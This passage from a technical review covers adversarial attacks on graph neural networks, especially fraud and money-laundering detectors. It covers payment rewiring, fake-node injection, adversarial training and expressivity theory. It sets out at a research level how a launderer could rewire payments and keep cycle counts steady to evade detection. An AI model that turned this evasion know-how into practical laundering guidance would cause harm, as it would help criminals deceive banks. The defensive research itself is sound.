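None of these three verifiers supports PNA, because none covers its standard deviation or its degree scalers. The minimum would be easy to add, since it is a maximum with the signs reversed. The scalers also look manageable, because GNNev already bounds the mean separately for each pair of deletion and insertion counts, and each pair fixes the degree and therefore the scaler. With δ = 1, one edit to the node with neighbours A, B and C would leave the amplified mean between 0.80 and 5.23. The standard deviation is the main obstacle, because it involves squares of unknown values and because the neighbour that widens the spread most depends on which others remain.

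Randomised smoothing, the voting method behind the Soft Medoid's certificates, avoids this problem because it uses only a network's predictions. It therefore works with any aggregator, including PNA, and with larger networks. Its guarantee is only probabilistic, and it covers the majority vote rather than the network's own prediction on the original graph. A node that smoothing fails to certify may still be robust, whereas an exact verifier always gives a definite answer if it finishes.

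## Fraud and money-laundering detection under edge edits

Most of the attack studies so far used citation networks, where few people have a reason to edit the edges. Fraudsters do have a reason, but they control only a small part of the graph. Fraudulent nodes and edges are also rare, which affects how researchers measure robustness.

### Review graphs and payment graphs

In the Yelp graph, the nodes are reviews and the task is to find the fake ones. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2025) uses a version with 45,900 reviews, 6,656 of them fake. An edge joins two reviews if they are by the same user, give the same product the same star rating, or appeared in the same month for the same product. In the Amazon graph, the nodes to classify are users.

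Money-laundering detection uses payment graphs, in which accounts are nodes and each transaction is a directed edge with its own amount and time. Two accounts may exchange many payments, so the graph is a multigraph, which can have several edges between the same two nodes. Heijmans and colleagues use synthetic data from IBM, which comes in versions with a higher (HI) or lower (LI) share of illicit transactions:

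| Dataset | Accounts | Transactions | Illicit share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small HI | 515,088 | 5,078,345 | 0.102% |
| Small LI | 705,907 | 6,924,049 | 0.051% |
| Medium HI | 2,077,023 | 31,898,238 | 0.110% |
| Medium LI | 2,032,095 | 31,251,483 | 0.051% |

Merging parallel payments into one edge would lose a lot of information here, because over 91% of the transactions are between pairs of accounts with more than one payment in the same direction. The network classifies each transaction as licit or illicit using the vectors of the two accounts and of the transaction itself.

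### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose four of a bank's 4,000 transactions are illicit. A detector that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate. A useful detector ranks the transactions by suspicion, and the illicit ones come 1st, 2nd, 5th and 10th. If the bank flags the top ten, it catches all four but also raises six false alarms, so accuracy is 99.85%, lower than if it had flagged nothing.

Precision is the share of flagged transactions that are illicit, and recall is the share of illicit transactions that the bank flags. Flagging more transactions raises recall but usually lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) summarises this trade-off over all cut-offs. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at the rank of each illicit transaction, which in the example gives (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/5 + 4/10)/4 = 0.75.

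Now suppose an attack pushes the second illicit transaction down to rank 40:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the illicit transactions | 1, 2, 5, 10 | 1, 4, 9, 40 |
| Accuracy when flagging the top ten | 99.85% | 99.80% |
| ROC-AUC | 0.9995 | 0.997 |
| PR-AUC | 0.75 | 0.48 |

ROC-AUC, another common measure, is the probability that a random illicit transaction ranks above a random licit one. It barely changes because nearly all of the 3,996 licit transactions still rank below all four illicit ones. Heijmans and colleagues use PR-AUC for this reason.

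A PR-AUC figure also needs a baseline. A random ranking has a PR-AUC about equal to the share of positives, which is 0.1% in this example but can be much higher in other datasets.

### Edits within a fraudster's reach

An edge budget can be a poor description of what fraudsters do. GNNev, the exact verifier, found that one new edge could hide a fraudulent Amazon user, but it did not check whether that user could create the edge. In the Yelp graph, nobody can add a single edge at will. Posting a review of a product that already received 30 reviews that month creates at least 30 edges at once. Changing a review's star rating, which looks like an attribute edit, also removes some edges and creates others.

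In a payment graph, a criminal can choose where to send money but cannot remove a completed payment from the bank's records, as Heijmans (2026) points out in the master's thesis *Adversarial Robustness of Multigraph Neural Networks*. The thesis therefore studies rewiring, which changes a payment's recipient but not its sender, amount or time. The thesis includes an earlier version of the paper by Heijmans and colleagues, which studies rewiring for the same reason.

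For the IBM data, the paper compares a criminal with an all-powerful adversary:

| | Criminal | Unconstrained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Payments it can redirect | Illicit ones | Any |
| Possible new receivers | Accounts with at least one illicit transaction | Any account |
| Budget | Up to 50% of illicit test transactions | Up to 10% of all test transactions |
| Largest budget on Small HI | About 805 payments | About 86,000 payments |

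The second adversary can redirect payments between strangers, which no money launderer could do. Both adversaries have white-box knowledge and carry out evasion attacks.

On Small HI, the criminal in this model coordinates all 6,357 accounts that ever send or receive an illicit transaction, although in reality these could belong to rival groups. The model also does not require accounts to receive the money they pass on. If account A pays B and B passes the money on to C, the criminal can redirect the first payment to D while B still pays C. However, the model does not let the criminal open new accounts, split payments or change their timing, all of which a real launderer could do.

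### How the attack rewires payments

The networks under attack, Multi-GIN and Multi-PNA, extend GIN and PNA to multigraphs with three additions from *Provably Powerful Graph Neural Networks for Directed Multigraphs* (2023). First, they pass vectors in both directions along each edge. Second, port numbering labels a node's edges so that the network can identify payments that involve the same counterparty. Third, ego IDs mark the node under examination so that the network can detect when a chain of payments returns to it. The paper proves that a sufficiently powerful network with all three can detect any directed pattern of edges.

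Earlier gradient attacks use one variable for each pair of nodes, so they cannot redirect one of two parallel payments and leave the other. Heijmans and colleagues give each payment its own variable p, the probability of rewiring it, and a probability for every possible new receiver. If p = 0.25 and the new receivers have probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, then during the search the payment goes to its original receiver with weight 0.75 and to the new ones with weights 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05. As in PGD, a projection keeps the sum of all p within the budget.

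Covering every combination of payment and receiver on Small HI would mean computing about 2.6 trillion scores, so the attack uses a version of PR-BCD that considers only a random block of payments and receivers at a time. For the criminal adversary on the two small datasets, the block holds every allowed rewiring.

The paper also tests whether the attack can avoid leaving visible traces. Money launderers often send funds back and forth between two accounts or around a triangle, so a bank might monitor how many such cycles its payment graph contains. The attack can include a penalty for changing these counts:

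penalty = [(change in number of 2-cycles)² + (change in number of 3-cycles)²] / 2n,

where n is the number of accounts and parallel payments count once. Suppose three accounts make the payments A→B, B→A, B→C and C→A. There is one 2-cycle, between A and B, and one 3-cycle, A→B→C→A. Redirecting the last payment from A to B creates a second 2-cycle and destroys the 3-cycle, so the penalty is (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3. (The search itself uses a smooth approximation of these counts.)

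The attack multiplies the penalty by a weight λ. On the synthetic patterns described next, raising λ from 0 to 0.05 kept the cycle counts much closer to their original values. It weakened the attack only slightly, raising the network's average PR-AUC under attack from 79.5% to 80.4%. Higher values of λ weakened the attack further and barely improved the counts.

The penalty covers only global counts of short cycles, so an attack could break a triangle in one part of the graph and create one elsewhere without being penalized. A bank that tracks longer cycles or individual accounts might still notice the attack. The experiments on the IBM data do not use the penalty.

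### Results on synthetic laundering patterns

The first experiments use random multigraphs of 8,192 accounts, in which each account has a yes-or-no label for each of 11 patterns. Four patterns are based on the account's number of incoming payments, outgoing payments, distinct senders or distinct receivers. Five are directed cycles through the account, one for each length from two to six payments. The other two are scatter-gather, in which money spreads over several intermediaries and comes together again, and the biclique, in which every account in one group pays every account in another.

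Heijmans's thesis points out that these patterns depend on counts, which the mean and the maximum discard. The experiments therefore use a six-layer Multi-GIN, which aggregates by summing. The training and test graphs are separate, so the network cannot memorise the test graph.

The network's macro PR-AUC, the average over the 11 patterns, was about 99% without an attack and about 80% when the attack rewired 10% of the payments. A random ranking would score about 32% here, because the patterns are much more common than laundering is in the IBM data.

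Losses varied widely between patterns, which the macro average does not show. PR-AUC for cycles of five and six payments fell from nearly perfect to below 60%, while scatter-gather and bicliques lost much less. Changing only the receivers cannot alter an account's number of outgoing payments and hardly alters its number of distinct receivers, so the attack could do little to the two patterns defined by those counts. If those two did not change at all, the other nine lost about 23 points on average.

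These figures are hard to interpret because rewiring can change the correct answer. An account is positive for the incoming-payments pattern if it receives more than three payments. If it receives four and the attack redirects one, only three remain, so a negative prediction is correct for the edited graph but wrong according to the original label. Similarly, if the attack redirects one payment in a six-payment cycle, an account on that cycle may no longer be on any cycle of that length.

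Heijmans and colleagues do not report recomputing the labels after rewiring, and their attack formula compares predictions on the edited graph with fixed labels, which suggests that they did not. If so, part of the 19-point fall comes from outdated labels rather than the network's mistakes. Training the attack could even favor edits that destroy a pattern, because they are an easy way to make the prediction differ from the old label. Long cycles can be broken at more payments, so outdated labels could also explain why performance fell most on them. Recomputing the labels on the edited graphs would show how much of the fall comes from the network's mistakes.

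### Results on the IBM data

The IBM labels remain valid under the criminal threat model. A redirected illicit payment still moves money between criminal accounts, so it remains illicit, and the adversary does not alter licit payments.

The attack reduced the PR-AUC of a two-layer Multi-GIN by up to a fifth of its original value when it could redirect half of the illicit test transactions. When it could redirect at most 5% of them, the relative loss stayed below 5% on both small datasets. A launderer would therefore have to reorganise a large share of the operation to reduce detection substantially. Random rewiring between criminal accounts did much less damage than the attack, so the choice of payments and receivers mattered.

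The unconstrained adversary did far more damage. Redirecting 10% of all test transactions cut PR-AUC by 39% to 70%, depending on the dataset. Random rewiring cut it by 19% to 64%, and on the two Medium datasets its effect was within six percentage points of the learned attack's. Most of that damage came from the number of payments changed. On Small HI, 10% of all test transactions is about 100 times as many payments as half of the illicit transactions. These results are weak evidence of what a money launderer could achieve.

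### Multi-GIN and Multi-PNA

The appendix to the paper repeats the criminal attack against Multi-PNA, which has PNA's four aggregators and three degree scalers. With half of the illicit test transactions redirected, the relative losses in PR-AUC were:

| Network and edits | Small HI | Small LI |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-PNA, learned attack | about 3% | about 24% |
| Multi-PNA, random rewiring | 2% | 4% |
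| Multi-GIN, learned attack | at most about 20% | at most about 20% |

Heijmans and colleagues plot a curve for Multi-GIN on each dataset but give a number only for Multi-GIN's largest loss across the two. Multi-PNA lost more than that on Small LI and almost nothing on Small HI.

The results do not show which network is more robust, because each loss comes from a single trained model and could change by an unknown amount after retraining. On the synthetic patterns, where Heijmans and colleagues trained three models, the scores under attack had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. But those scores average over 11 patterns with thousands of examples each, while the Small LI test data has only 802 illicit transactions. Multi-PNA's losses also differed by a factor of eight between two similar datasets, so the difference between networks could be due to chance.

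Relative losses can also be misleading when the networks start from different scores. A network that falls from 70% to 53% loses 24% of its score, and one that falls from 60% to 48% loses 20%, but the first is still the better detector.

Multi-PNA's small loss on Small HI could also be due to a weak attack, since the learned attack hardly beat random rewiring there. The smooth approximations of PNA's maximum and minimum may have led the search to poor edits, although the same attack method clearly worked on Small LI.

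Even a reliable ranking would not show the effect of the aggregator alone, because Multi-GIN and Multi-PNA also differ in the steps before aggregation. Multi-GIN adds the sender's vector to the payment's vector and applies σ before summing the results. Multi-PNA passes the vectors of the sender, the receiver and the payment through an MLP before aggregating.

It is unclear whether PNA's losses come from the maximum and minimum, the scalers or the trained weights. An ablation could separate these effects by removing PNA's aggregators or scalers one at a time and attacking each version, but none of the attack studies discussed so far does this. Rewiring would be an informative test for the scalers because it changes them at the old and new receivers in the forward direction but does not change any of them in the backward direction.

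### Attacks by fraud gangs

Choi and colleagues describe their work as the first on attacks against graph neural networks built for fraud detection. In their scenario, a gang creates fake nodes and connects them to the graph so that the detector will classify the gang's existing fraudulent nodes as legitimate. The gang also chooses the fake nodes' attributes, so the attack goes beyond a structural edit.

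The attack, MonTi, uses a trained neural network to generate the attributes and edges of all the fake nodes at once. The gang knows the original graph and some of the labels but not the detector's parameters, so it plans the attack on a substitute detector. Besides Yelp, the tests covered GossipCop-S, a graph of news articles in which the fraudulent nodes are fake news, and LifeIns, a graph of insurance claims from a real company.

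The table gives the share of the gang's nodes that escaped detection before and after the attack. Each detector's substitute was a network of the same type, trained from a different random start.

| Detector | How it combines neighbours | GossipCop-S | Yelp | LifeIns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Degree-weighted sum | 47% → 93% | 87% → 92% | 28% → 99% |
| GraphSAGE | Mean | 26% → 97% | 44% → 65% | 14% → 61% |
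| GAT | Sum with learned weights | 11% → 94% | 35% → 93% | 17% → 100% |
| CARE-GNN | Selects similar neighbours first | 48% → 90% | 30% → 32% | 16% → 27% |
| PC-GNN | Selects similar neighbours first | 56% → 90% | 59% → 70% | 16% → 21% |
| GAGA | Groups neighbours by known label first | 22% → 47% | 28% → 38% | 16% → 35% |

The last three were designed for fraud detection and were generally more robust. Choi and colleagues suggest that selecting similar neighbours limits the influence of the fake nodes. They attribute GAGA's robustness to its grouping, which places the fake nodes with the unlabelled neighbours because they have no known labels.

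The GCN's small increase on Yelp is not evidence of robustness, because it missed 87% of the gang's reviews even before the attack and its ROC-AUC was only 0.58, barely better than guessing. CARE-GNN's good result on Yelp depended on the substitute network used to plan the attack. When Choi and colleagues used a GCN as the substitute, the share of the gang's reviews that escaped detection rose from 32% to 56% for CARE-GNN and from 70% to 94% for PC-GNN. The attacks planned on matching architectures were therefore much less damaging than they could have been. A detector that filters neighbours may be a poor substitute for planning attacks, even if the detector itself is easy to fool.

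The budgets were also generous. On Yelp, the average gang could add about 25 fake reviews with 2,120 edges, while the average gang in the test data had about five reviews to hide. Larger gangs were more successful. On GossipCop-S, an attack planned on a GCN raised the share of targets that escaped CARE-GNN from 48% to 59% for neighbourhoods of at most ten nodes, and from 55% to 99% for those of more than 1,000. But the budget grew with the neighbourhood, and the smallest gangs could add only one node, so the effect of size can't be separated from that of the budget.

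Choi and colleagues also tested how much the choice of edges and attributes mattered. On GossipCop-S, 89% of the gang's nodes evaded detection by CARE-GNN under the full attack, 80% when the fake nodes had random edges, and 78% when they had attributes copied from random existing nodes. For GAGA, the figures were 44%, 39% and 26%. Much of the damage to GAGA therefore came from well-chosen attributes, so results from attacks like this one cannot be used to judge robustness to edge edits alone.

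The comparison also gives no ranking of sum, mean and max, because no detector in the table uses a maximum and the networks differ in far more than how they combine neighbours. For example, GraphSAGE, which uses a mean, did better than GCN and GAT on LifeIns, but it also gives a node's own vector separate weights, which could protect the node from the influence of new neighbours.

### Adversarial training as a defence

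For adversarial training on the synthetic patterns, Heijmans and colleagues attack the current network at every training step, then update its weights to make better predictions on the attacked graph. The table shows macro PR-AUC on test graphs when a new attack on the trained network rewires 10% of the payments:

| Budget during training | With cycle penalty | Without cycle penalty |
|---|---|---|
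| No adversarial training | 80.4% | 79.5% |
| 0.5% of payments | 87.6% | 88.1% |
| 2% of payments | 88.2% | 88.7% |
| 10% of payments | 87.8% | 88.7% |

Adversarial training recovered nearly half of the loss, and PR-AUC on unedited graphs stayed near 99%. Surprisingly, the gain hardly depended on the training budget, though preparing for a 10% attack might seem more useful than preparing for a 0.5% one. Outdated labels could be one reason. If Heijmans and colleagues kept the original labels after the edits, even a network that recognised every pattern in the new graph would score below 100%, and 88% might be close to the best possible score. With adversarial training, the network would then also learn to flag patterns that no longer exist.

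On the IBM data, a trained Multi-GIN was trained further on graphs in which the attack had redirected 20% of the illicit payments. An attack on half of the illicit payments then did about as much damage as random rewiring had done to the undefended network. Raising the test budget, the share of illicit payments attacked at test time, from 20% to 50% did not increase the loss. The training budget did matter here. On Small HI, a network trained with a budget of 10% lost more PR-AUC at every test budget than one trained with 20%. The further training changed PR-AUC on clean graphs by at most 1.3 percentage points.

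Training against the unconstrained adversary, with 5% of all transactions redirected, lowered clean PR-AUC more, by 2.0 to 6.5 points. It improved robustness on all four datasets at larger attack budgets, but on Small HI and Medium LI the defended network scored lower than the ordinary one until the attack redirected more than 2% of transactions. A bank that expects only small changes to its payment graph might therefore be better off without this defence.

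These tests are stronger than many earlier ones because the attacks target the defended network's own weights and the test data comes from separate graphs or a later period. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) found basic limitations in the learning setting that earlier research had used for this defence. For instance, when the test nodes are already in the training graph, a network may have seen their original edges, which makes it hard to tell robustness from memorization. Heijmans and colleagues avoid that problem, but they train and test with the same kind of edit, so it is unclear whether their networks would also resist new accounts, different amounts or changes to the sender.

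Adversarial training can also work without running an attack during training. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Galli, Venturi and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a detector of malicious connections in computer networks, where nodes are network addresses and edges are the connections between them. An intruder who controls a machine can hide by opening harmless connections to random other machines, which adds edges but cannot delete any. This intruder does not know the detector's parameters and cannot see its predictions.

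Galli and colleagues train the detector with copies of harmless connections from the training data, which they attach to nodes with very few connections. They consider these nodes more vulnerable and therefore attractive to intruders trying to avoid detection. The detector trains on the original data for 100 rounds, then for another 100 with a growing number of copies.

The largest gain was for a botnet called Menti. When the intruder added between one and 20 harmless connections, the ordinary detector found an average of 2.7% of the malicious connections, and the hardened one found 92.6%. These averages must cover only the attacked graphs, because both detectors found all of Menti's connections in the clean test data. Adding malicious connections was less effective, because large numbers form a pattern that the detector recognises. Adding new nodes had an effect only when there were more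 than 100.

On clean data, the hardened detectors were about as accurate as before. For attacked graphs, Galli and colleagues report only the detection rate (recall). A detector that flagged every connection would score 100%, so their results do not show how many false alarms the hardened detectors raise when an intruder edits the graph. They also tested only one architecture, E-GraphSAGE, and did not compare aggregators.

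## Does telling more neighbourhoods apart make a model more fragile?

Rewiring a six-node cycle into two triangles changes no prediction of a network limited by colour refinement, but it might change the output of a more expressive one. In general form, the argument that expressive power makes networks fragile has four steps:

1. A more expressive aggregator can give different outputs to more pairs of neighbourhoods.
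2. Some of those pairs differ by a single edge.
3. The output of a network with that aggregator therefore changes under more single edits.
4. Its predictions therefore flip more often.

Steps 1 and 2 are correct because, of sum, mean and max, only the sum separates one clean neighbour from two. Step 3 is true of what a network can do, but not of every trained network, because the weights determine which differences reach the output. Even where step 3 holds, step 4 does not follow, because an edit can change the output too little to push the scores across the boundary between two classes and flip the prediction.

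### Changing the output without changing the class

Suppose an account has several clean neighbours, and an adversary connects it to flagged accounts one at a time. Flagged neighbours have value 1 and clean ones have value 0. One network scores the account by the sum of its neighbours' values minus 3.5, and another by their maximum minus 0.5. Both classify the account as suspicious if its score is positive, so the margin is the absolute value of the score.

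| Flagged neighbours | Score with sum | Score with max |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

For an account that starts with no flagged neighbours, the sum network's output changes with every insertion, but its prediction flips only at the fourth. The max network's output changes only at the first insertion, which also flips its prediction. An account that starts with three flagged neighbours withstands more insertions under the maximum than under the sum.

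The two networks test different properties, but a sum network can also test whether any neighbour is flagged, as the max network does. It computes s − σ(s − 1) − 0.5 from the sum s, which gives −0.5 if no neighbour is flagged and 0.5 otherwise. This sum network makes the same predictions as the max network on every graph, so the two are equally robust. Schönherr and Lutz's results imply that, on graphs up to a fixed size, a sum network can likewise match a max or mean network on any node property the latter can test. Greater expressive power therefore adds fragile networks to the available choices without removing the robust ones.

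More expressive models could still tend to be more fragile, if training produces fragile solutions whenever the model allows them. Comparisons of trained networks so far show no such pattern. Liu and colleagues' mean networks withstood fewer deletions than their more expressive sum networks, and Multi-PNA lost less performance than Multi-GIN on one payment dataset and more on another.

### How far one edit can move a whole network

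A Lipschitz constant limits how far the output moves, which matters more for step 4 than whether it moves at all. The earlier results of this kind covered a single aggregation step. For whole networks, researchers compare computation trees. A node's computation tree starts with the node itself as the root, then branches to its neighbours, then to their neighbours, and so on, with one level for each layer of the network. The tree contains everything that can influence the node's final vector.

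Rauchwerger, Jegelka and Levie (2024), in *Generalization, Expressivity, and Universality of Graph Neural Networks on Attributed Graphs*, measure the distance between two such trees from the root down. They add the difference between the roots' attributes to the smallest total change needed to turn one collection of subtrees into the other, and they measure the change between two subtrees in the same way. Their networks use a normalised sum, which divides the sum over the neighbours by the number of nodes in the graph. Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, prove that networks with normalised sums, means, maxima or minima are Lipschitz continuous for distances of this general kind, using a version based on the Hausdorff distance for the maximum and minimum.

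A prediction can be proved robust if we know a constant L such that each class score changes by at most L times the distance between the original and edited inputs. An edit at distance D then reduces the margin by at most 2LD. For example, suppose a single mean layer has L = 1, a margin of 0.8 and the neighbour values {0, 1, 1, 2}. Inserting a neighbour with the value 2 gives D = 0.2, so the margin is still at least 0.4 and the prediction doesn't change. Inserting one with the value 6 gives D = 1, so the margin could shrink by as much as 2, and the bound no longer guarantees that the prediction stays the same.

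Both insertions use one unit of an edge budget, which shows why these theorems give no general guarantee for a single edit. Conversely, the six-node cycle and the two triangles differ by four edits, but without node attributes their computation trees are identical, so their distance is zero.

The theorems also prove that the constant is finite, but they don't guarantee that it is small. With a normalised sum, one new neighbour on the 2,485-node version of Cora has a weight of 1/2,485. But the network's next step can multiply the result by 2,485, which restores the ordinary sum and raises the constant by the same factor.

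The 2026 result does not extend to ordinary sums on graphs with unlimited degrees. Such a sum can compute a node's degree, and under any distance that makes the degree Lipschitz continuous with constant L, nodes of different degree are at least 1/L apart. Because degrees are unlimited, no finite set of examples can lie close to every possible node. Wittig and colleagues need such a set to guarantee that a network can learn an algorithm from a finite training set. This obstacle to their proof does not mean that a sum is highly sensitive to edits, since inserting one edge still changes a degree by exactly one.

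Graph neural networks can be both expressive and Lipschitz continuous. Rauchwerger and colleagues prove that two graphs are close, under the distance they use, exactly when all networks of the kind they study give them similar outputs. These networks can therefore separate any two graphs at a positive distance without abrupt changes in their output.

An aggregator can also be both less expressive and less stable than another. An attention mechanism averages the neighbours with learned weights that add up to one. Repeating every neighbour the same number of times doesn't change this average, so attention separates no pair of neighbourhoods that the mean cannot separate after a suitable transformation. Yet Nikolentzos and Skianis prove that attention need not be Lipschitz continuous for any of their three distances, whereas the sum is Lipschitz continuous for one of them. Suppose a node's neighbours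 are (100, 0) and (−100, 0), and the attention weights are proportional to e raised to the second entry. The average is (0, 0). Replacing (100, 0) with (100, 0.1) moves the first entry of the average to about 5, and larger first entries would move it further.

### When the correct answer changes too

The argument also assumes that a prediction should stay the same after an edge edit, but an edit can change the correct answer, as with the synthetic laundering patterns. Suppose an account is suspicious when more than three other accounts pay it, and it gains a fourth payer. If all accounts start with the same vector, a network that uses only means or only maxima makes the same prediction with or without the fourth payer. That prediction is robust under the usual definition, even though it is wrong in one of the two cases.

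Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, separate these cases with a reference classifier, which stands for the correct answer on every graph, edited or not. Their definitions apply only if the network agrees with the reference before the edit. An edited graph is adversarial if the reference keeps its answer and the network changes its prediction. It is an over-robust example if the reference changes its answer and the network does not. In the payment example, the reference is the rule about more than three payers:

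| Edit | Correct answer | Network changes its prediction | Network keeps its prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| From two payers to three | Stays legitimate | Adversarial example | Correct |
| From three payers to four | Becomes suspicious | Correct | Over-robust example |

A classifier that always gives the same answer has no adversarial examples, but it is over-robust wherever an allowed edit changes the reference's answer.

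Real graphs rarely come with such a rule, so Gosch and colleagues generated artificial ones. Each node belongs to one of two classes with equal probability. Its attributes come from a normal distribution around its class's average, and K is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Two nodes have an edge with probability 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% otherwise, which gives a node about four neighbours. Because the researchers know these probabilities, they can compute the most probable class of a new node from its attributes, its edges and the known classes of the other nodes. They use this class as their reference and count any change in it as a change of the true label.

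This can take only a few edges. Each neighbour in class A multiplies the odds in favour of A by about 0.63/0.15 = 4.2. Typical attributes multiply the odds in favour of a node's own class by 1.6 if K = 1, by 90 if K = 3 and by about 270,000 if K = 5. Suppose K = 3 and a node has attributes typical of class B but three neighbours in class A. The edges favour A by 74 to 1 and the attributes favour B by 90 to 1, so B is more probable. With a fourth neighbour in class A, the edges favour A by 311 to 1, and A becomes more probable.

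If the neighbours' vectors record only their classes, a network with a single mean or max layer again cannot detect the fourth neighbour. This lack of expressive power makes it wrong either before or after the edit. A sum network can be right both times because it can add up the evidence from each neighbour.

The next table shows the share of nodes whose most probable class changed when Gosch and colleagues connected them to nodes of the other class. It also shows the reference's accuracy with and without the edges.

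| K | Accuracy, attributes only | Accuracy with edges | One edit | Three edits | Two more edits than the degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0% | 90.3% | 11.2% | 53.8% | 100% |
| 1 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 46.8% | 99.4% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 14.3% | 51.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 9.1% |

Attacks on single nodes commonly use the last budget. When the edges matter for classification, a network that kept all its predictions under that budget would often be wrong about the edited graph.

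All the graph neural networks in the study, which included GCN and GraphSAGE, were over-robust to some degree. With K = 0.5 and a budget equal to the node's degree, 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness lay beyond the point where the most probable class changed. This was under a deliberately weak attack, which connects the target to the nodes of the other class with the most similar attributes. Under Nettack, the share was 11.4%. Adding label propagation, which spreads the known classes of training nodes along the edges, reduced the 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering accuracy. The study did not compare sum, mean and max in otherwise identical networks, so it gives no ranking of aggregators.

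Over-robustness is hard to measure on real data. On Cora ML, a GCN's predictions for nodes with one neighbour withstood a median of more than ten edits of the weak kind. Gosch and colleagues suspect that the GCN's most robust predictions are over-robust, but they could not confirm this without a reference classifier.

Whether a model is wrong to keep its prediction after an edge edit also depends on what the label describes. In the payment rule, the label is a fact about the edges, so adding an edge can make the old label false. A fraudster who befriends honest users is still a fraudster, so the bank wants the model to keep its prediction, even if a well-informed observer of the new graph would now guess otherwise. The definition of Gosch and colleagues fits better when someone takes over an honest account and its new connections are the only sign of the change.

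They also prove that, for a newly added node, accuracy and robustness need not conflict if both adversarial and over-robust examples count as failures. The classifier that always picks the most probable class is then optimal on both measures. The proof assumes that the network can represent this classifier, and a network with too little expressive power might not. Even if the network can represent it, the proof does not guarantee that training will find it.

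### What expressive networks learn in practice

Campi, Gosch and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on two networks, PPGN and I²-GNN, that can separate more graphs than colour refinement can. The task was to count small patterns in a graph, including triangles, 4-cycles and chordal cycles (4-cycles with one diagonal). In theory, PPGN can count patterns of three nodes and I²-GNN can count patterns of four.

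The researchers generated 5,000 random graphs of 30 nodes and trained each network five times. They then attacked 100 test graphs for which the trained network had given the correct count, with edit limits from 1% to 25% of the average number of edges. After every edit, an exact algorithm recomputed the true count, so outdated labels could not inflate the results. An attack succeeded if the network's rounded answer was wrong for the edited graph and its error had more than doubled.

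The table summarises the success rate over all budgets, where 1 would mean that every attack succeeded at every budget. In the "same count" columns, the attack could use only edits that left the true count unchanged.

| Pattern | PPGN, any edits | PPGN, same count | I²-GNN, any edits | I²-GNN, same count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 4-cycle | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
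| Chordal cycle | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.41 |

PPGN's failures on four-node patterns are less surprising, because the theory guarantees only that it can count three-node patterns. But I²-GNN also failed often on four-node patterns that it can in principle count. An edit can keep the count the same by destroying one 4-cycle and creating another, so Campi and colleagues also tried edits that left every copy of the pattern in place. With these edits, I²-GNN's score for 4-cycles was still 0.66.

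A second experiment suggests that the training data contributes to the fragility. When I²-GNN was trained on sparse ten-node graphs, its average error in counting 4-cycles was 0.035 on similar graphs and 2.16 on much denser ones. Training on dense graphs from the start gave an error of 0.028, so the network could count accurately in them. Retraining only its final layers on dense graphs left an error of 0.19, which suggests that the earlier layers had also learned something narrower than a general way to count. The successful attacks may partly exploit the same weakness, because many of the edited graphs had unusual counts or more edges than the originals.

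These results show that a network does not always learn what it can represent. They do not show that less expressive networks are more robust, because Campi and colleagues did not attack an ordinary message-passing network. On unedited graphs, GIN miscounted triangles by 2.6 on average and 4-cycles by 6.3, compared with 0.007 and 0.25 for I²-GNN. An attack can succeed by raising the error just above 0.5, so an expressive network could fail this test and still count better than GIN.

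### Flipped weight bits

*On the Relationship Between Robustness and Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks* (Kummer, Gansterer and Kriege, 2025) studies an adversary that flips bits in the computer memory storing the network's weights, without editing the graph's edges or changing the graph in any other way. The experiments measured how many different graphs untrained networks with random weights could still distinguish after the flips.

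Networks with the function σ were especially vulnerable because flipping the sign of a weight can make a value negative, and σ then sets it to zero, erasing any difference it carried. Kummer and colleagues therefore measure how easily a network loses expressive power, not whether more expressive power makes its predictions fragile. Their attack could make a network less sensitive to some edge edits, because a network that no longer distinguishes two graphs makes the same prediction for both.
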